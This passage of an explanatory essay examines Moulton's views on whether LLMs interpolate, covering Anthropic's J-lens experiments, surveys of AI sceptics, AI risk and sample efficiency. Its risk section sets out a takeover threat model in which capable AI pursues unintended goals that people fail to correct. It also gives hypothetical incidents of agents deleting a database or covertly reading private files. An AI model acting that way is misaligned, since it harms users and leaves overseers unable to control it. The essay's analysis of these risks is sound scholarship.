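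$$x = \sum_i \lambda_i x_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

All such averages form the convex hull of the data. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. Any point outside the hull is an extrapolation.

Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds

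$$N = \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

This is about 51 points in 20 dimensions, 11 trillion in 100, and more than $10^{147}$ in 1,000. The theorem describes a limit, so these figures are only a guide. A hull has to surround the new point in every direction, including all the diagonals, and high-dimensional spaces have too many directions for any realistic dataset to cover.

They found the same pattern in real images. A trained image network summarised each picture as 512 numbers, from which they kept a random selection. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, lay inside the hull of the million training images. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. New points still tend to fall outside the hull when the data vary only along a curve, as long as the curve winds through many dimensions. They conclude that today's models are nearly always extrapolating.

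Moulton thinks this misses what people mean when they say that LLMs interpolate. A two-dimensional example, not his, shows the problem. If 1,000 training points are spaced evenly around a circle, a new point on the circle halfway between two neighbours is clearly an interpolation in the everyday sense. But the convex hull of the training points is a polygon with its corners on the circle, so the new point lies outside it by about five millionths of the radius and is an extrapolation under the strict definition.

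The theorem also depends only on where the data lie, so a program that copies the label of the most similar training image is "extrapolating" too. The result therefore can't show that a neural network does anything cleverer than look things up. Moulton is right to reject this argument, even though it would have helped his side.

Balestriero and colleagues partly agree, concluding that being inside or outside the hull is a poor indicator of how well a model will do on new data. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) looked at the last hidden layer of typical networks and found that most test examples were *inside* the hull, but that closeness to the training data was a better guide to accuracy. Closeness is also nearer to the ordinary meaning of "interpolation", but it is hard to apply to LLMs. No training text contained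 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, yet each step of such a proof may resemble something in the training text. Whether the proof would count as interpolation depends on how one measures the distance between two proofs, and mathematicians have no agreed way to do that.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Moulton also shared an experiment on what happens inside a model before it answers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method for reading and changing some of Claude's intermediate steps.

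Each layer of an LLM produces a long list of numbers. An older technique, the logit lens, takes the numbers $h_l$ at layer $l$ and sends them straight to the output stage. Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives the formula:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_l)$$

Here $\text{norm}$ rescales the numbers and $W_U$ converts them into a score for each word. The result shows which word the model would produce next if the remaining layers added nothing. For each word in the vocabulary, Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead finds the pattern of internal activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word *at some later point*. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly.) Anthropic calls the set of these patterns the J-space. It can hold only dozens of concepts at once, and more than 90% of the network's activity lies outside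 it.

The researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude answered 8. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens showed a "spider" pattern partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced it with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered 6.

In another test they replaced "France" with "China" while Claude was answering questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If Claude had used a separate copy of the country for each question, the change could have affected at most one answer. Swaps outside the J-space usually made no difference, according to Mowshowitz's summary (*No Space Like J-Space*) of the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated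 some of the findings on an open-weight model.

Much of what Claude does bypasses the J-space. When the researchers deleted its most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing. They also gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The parrot description fits the continuation fairly well, but it doesn't fit the switch of authors.

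These results count most against Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that LLMs lack even implicit intentions. They argue that "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true when the word enters the network, but later layers add information from the surrounding words, which is how a "spider" pattern can arise from a sentence about webs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe an implicit intention as an internal representation that explains the speaker's words. The "spider" pattern helps explain Claude's answer, since changing the pattern changes the answer.

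They could reply that the pattern represents the *word* "spider", not the animal, since the J-lens finds patterns by their effect on words. Bender and Koller made a similar point in 2020, when they wrote that a network's internal representations reflect meaning only weakly because nothing interprets them. The swap shows that Claude uses an intermediate concept, and the test with France shows that it can use one concept for several purposes, but neither shows what connects the concept to actual spiders. These results are good evidence of some understanding if understanding means using concepts correctly, but they are incomplete evidence if it also requires a connection to the world.

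The J-lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Anthropic doesn't know what determines which concepts enter the J-space.

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness, which holds that people become aware of information when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once. Anthropic states that the experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences. It invited a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, from Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory. Their questions influenced the report while Anthropic was still writing it. A critic, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. Choosing patterns because they lead to words and then finding that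 Claude can put them into words also carries some risk of circularity. The spider test is less open to this worry, because the way the J-lens picks out "ant" doesn't guarantee that the answer will be 6.

### Are the sceptics a small minority?

Moulton says that the prominent academic sceptics are a small minority in their field, and he compares AI scepticism with climate denial. Reviews of the scientific literature have found that at least 97% of papers that take a position on the cause of global warming attribute it to humans. But there appears to be no recent survey of AI researchers on whether LLMs understand language, so his claim that the sceptics are a small minority is unsupported.

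The closest evidence is a survey of language-technology researchers from 2022, before ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* asked whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 51% agreed. Opinion may well have moved towards Moulton's view since then. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, but someone could agree with them and still think LLMs understand language.

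The comparison with climate denial fits sceptics who still say that LLMs can't write working programs, because they are denying something easy to observe. It fits Hattiangadi and Schoubye less well, because they accept what LLMs can do and disagree about what meaning requires. A survey couldn't settle that disagreement, even if most researchers were against them.

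## What has he said about AI risk and the pace of progress?

Moulton appears never to have published an essay on whether AI could destroy humanity, or an estimate of the probability that it will. He has made passing remarks about AI incidents and the future of AI, and a more substantial conjecture about how AI might come to learn from less experience.

### Which parts of the risk argument does he support?

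AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* opens with an argument about "competent non-aligned agents". According to this argument, people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, but won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. People will also build or select the systems to be highly competent, so the systems will gain the power to achieve their goals. AIs will then control most of the future and steer it away from what people value.

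The argument can be condensed into three premises:

1. AI becomes very capable.
2. It pursues goals that people did not intend.
3. People fail to correct it.

The third premise is needed because a system with a bad goal is expensive but doesn't threaten humanity as long as its developers can notice the problem, switch the system off and retrain it. In its version, AI Impacts includes this premise in the claim that AIs will gain power.

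*The Problem*, an essay that presents the case for extreme danger, puts most weight on the first premise. It argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level, and that systems as general as people will probably soon lead to systems that far surpass people at everything, including science and war. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years at 10% in one estimate and the existential threat at more than 50% in another, from April 2024. The second estimate has no stated time limit, so the two don't necessarily conflict, but the gap between them shows why it's risky to guess anyone's number from their general outlook.

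Moulton's posts support the first premise, at least as a description of what AI can already do. He counts long proofs and finding software vulnerabilities as signs of intelligence, and he argued in his 2020 essay that models keep improving as they grow. He doesn't seem to have argued for the other two premises. Someone could agree with him about capability and still accept the counterargument, which AI Impacts also lists, that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

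Some invented numbers show how little the first premise settles. Suppose a person gives it a probability of 90%, gives the second 50% if the first is true, and gives the third 20% if the first two are true. The probability of all three is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.09$$

or 9%. Becoming certain of the first premise raises this only to 10%. Raising the third from 20% to 80% quadruples it to 36%. Moulton's confidence in what models can do is therefore compatible with almost any level of worry.

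In 2023 a reader on The Motte urged moultano to post his essay on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. He replied that he hadn't read enough of the site to know its norms, but thought the essay would interest people there. So he was not a regular participant in the debate there, though he may have followed it elsewhere.

### What does "just not as bad" commit him to?

In September 2026 Moulton remarked that Anthropic had disclosed events similar to others but "just not as bad". He was comparing incidents by severity, which can mean the damage an AI system did, the damage it could have done, or how long it went unnoticed. An incident can be severe by one of these measures and mild by another. For example, one company's agent might delete a database and its developers might notice within a minute, while another company's agent might read a few private files every day for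 a year without changing anything. The first does more visible damage, but the second gives more reason to doubt that people can keep such systems under control.

Counting incidents wouldn't settle which company's record is worse. A company that searches its records harder will find more incidents, and nobody can turn the counts into rates without knowing how many tasks each company's agents attempted.

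AI incidents can be relevant to the second and third premises without establishing either. An agent that does harm while carrying out a task people gave it is pursuing an intended goal by unintended means, rather than a goal of its own, though it might do as much damage. When a company finds and discloses an incident, that is some evidence against the third premise, but it can't show how many incidents nobody noticed. Saying that one company's incidents were milder than another's doesn't commit Moulton to a view on any of this.

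### Could AI learn from far fewer attempts?

Moulton conjectures that humans learn from few samples using a lot of computation, an approach that AI researchers have barely explored. He thinks that because of reinforcement learning, a breakthrough in this area would matter more now than it once would have.

A rough calculation, not his, suggests that people do belong in that region. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, or very roughly 225 billion words, which is more than 2,000 times as many. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged that $10^{15}$ operations per second would probably be enough. Thirteen years is about $4 \times 10^8$ seconds, so the child's total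 is

$$10^{15} \times 4 \times 10^{8} = 4 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. Training GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$. On these figures, the child and the model use similar amounts of computation, but the child spends thousands of times more of it per word. The brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, though, and most of a child's brain activity has nothing to do with words. Children also learn from what they see and touch, which the word count leaves out.

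For most of the history of LLMs, developers had little reason to imitate this because text was plentiful, and training on another page was easier than finding a way to learn more from the last one. But in reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own samples by attempting tasks, some of which take hours.

Suppose a model needs 10,000 two-hour attempts to learn a skill, or 20,000 hours in total. (This example isn't Moulton's either.) If the model became ten times as sample-efficient, it would need 1,000 attempts, or 2,000 hours. That saves 18,000 hours, or 18 for each remaining attempt. If an hour of study uses as much computation as an hour of attempting the skill, the better method could spend 18 hours studying each attempt and still use no more computation than the old one.

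A developer with enough computers could run all 10,000 attempts at once and finish in two hours. Sample efficiency therefore saves the most *time* when the work is hard to do in parallel, such as when a robot has to handle real objects or an expert has to grade each result. If grading each result takes the expert 15 minutes, the tenfold gain cuts the grading time from 2,500 hours to 250.

A long attempt may also teach the model very little. In pretraining, the model learns from its prediction of each token. A two-hour attempt graded only "pass" or "fail" provides at most one bit of information, and if just 1% of attempts pass, the average is about 0.08 bits. A person who fails at something for two hours usually has some idea of which step went wrong. A method that could extract a similar lesson from the record of an attempt would give the model much more to learn from than the score does.

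### How little explored is this region?

It is no longer neglected in pretraining. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) projected that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. That gives developers a commercial reason to get more out of each page.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied almost exactly Moulton's case in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*. They fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and asked how good a model could become with unlimited computation. Making the model larger and repeating the text more often eventually led to overfitting. They got better results with a penalty on large parameters about 30 times stronger than usual, and better still by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. They estimated that the combined method, at its limit, could match the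 ordinary method with about a fifth of the data. A single network one-eighth the size of the group, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit from averaging.

This supports Moulton's idea that computation can substitute for data. But it counts against his 2020 remark that regularisation hurts performance, because strong regularisation was part of what made learning from little text work. A fivefold gain is small next to the more than 2,000-fold gap between GPT-3 and a child.

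Reinforcement learning has a longer history of such work. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that beat the human benchmark on the median game after the equivalent of two hours of play. The system learned a model of each game and used it to search through possible moves, so it replaced some real experience with computation. But an Atari game is much easier to model than a software project or a negotiation, because it has a small set of moves and a score that changes often.

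One result with LLMs is less relevant than it looks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small mathematical model on a single problem, and its score on a standard set of competition problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. However, the model attempted that one problem many times, so the method reduced the number of problems needed but not the number of attempts. The model had also already trained on a lot of mathematics, and the new training may have mostly brought out abilities it already had.

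"Little-explored" is therefore too strong for learning from limited data in general. It better describes the case that matters most to Moulton's argument, in which an LLM learns a long, unfamiliar task from a handful of attempts.

### What a breakthrough would change

The same weakness leads some people to worry less about current AI. In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis finds it hard to picture today's methods killing everyone, even if AI used them to improve itself as far as they allow. One reason is that deep learning needs much more data than people do to develop a given ability. Ruthenis also thinks it tends to learn the shallowest version of an ability that fits the data, staying as close to a lookup table as possible.

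If Moulton's breakthrough happened, it would remove the first of these reasons and perhaps weaken the second, since a model that learns from few examples can't rely on having seen something similar. Ruthenis's reassurance therefore applies only to current methods. But the breakthrough wouldn't necessarily strengthen the overall risk argument. Developers would have fewer chances to notice a model learning a dangerous skill if it needed only a few attempts, but it might also learn from a few corrections.

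Moulton's conjecture doesn't include a date. His clearest prediction is that AI will not suddenly disappear. That is a safe prediction because people who have downloaded a model's parameters can keep running it even if the company that trained it fails. A financial crash could stop companies from training larger models without taking away the existing ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, makes a much bolder forecast. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so their forecast doesn't depend on the breakthrough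 Moulton describes, although faster research could make such a breakthrough more likely. Their forecast for AI researchers could turn out wrong by the end of 2027. Moulton's prediction would come true even if AI stalled next year, and also if it took over all of AI research.
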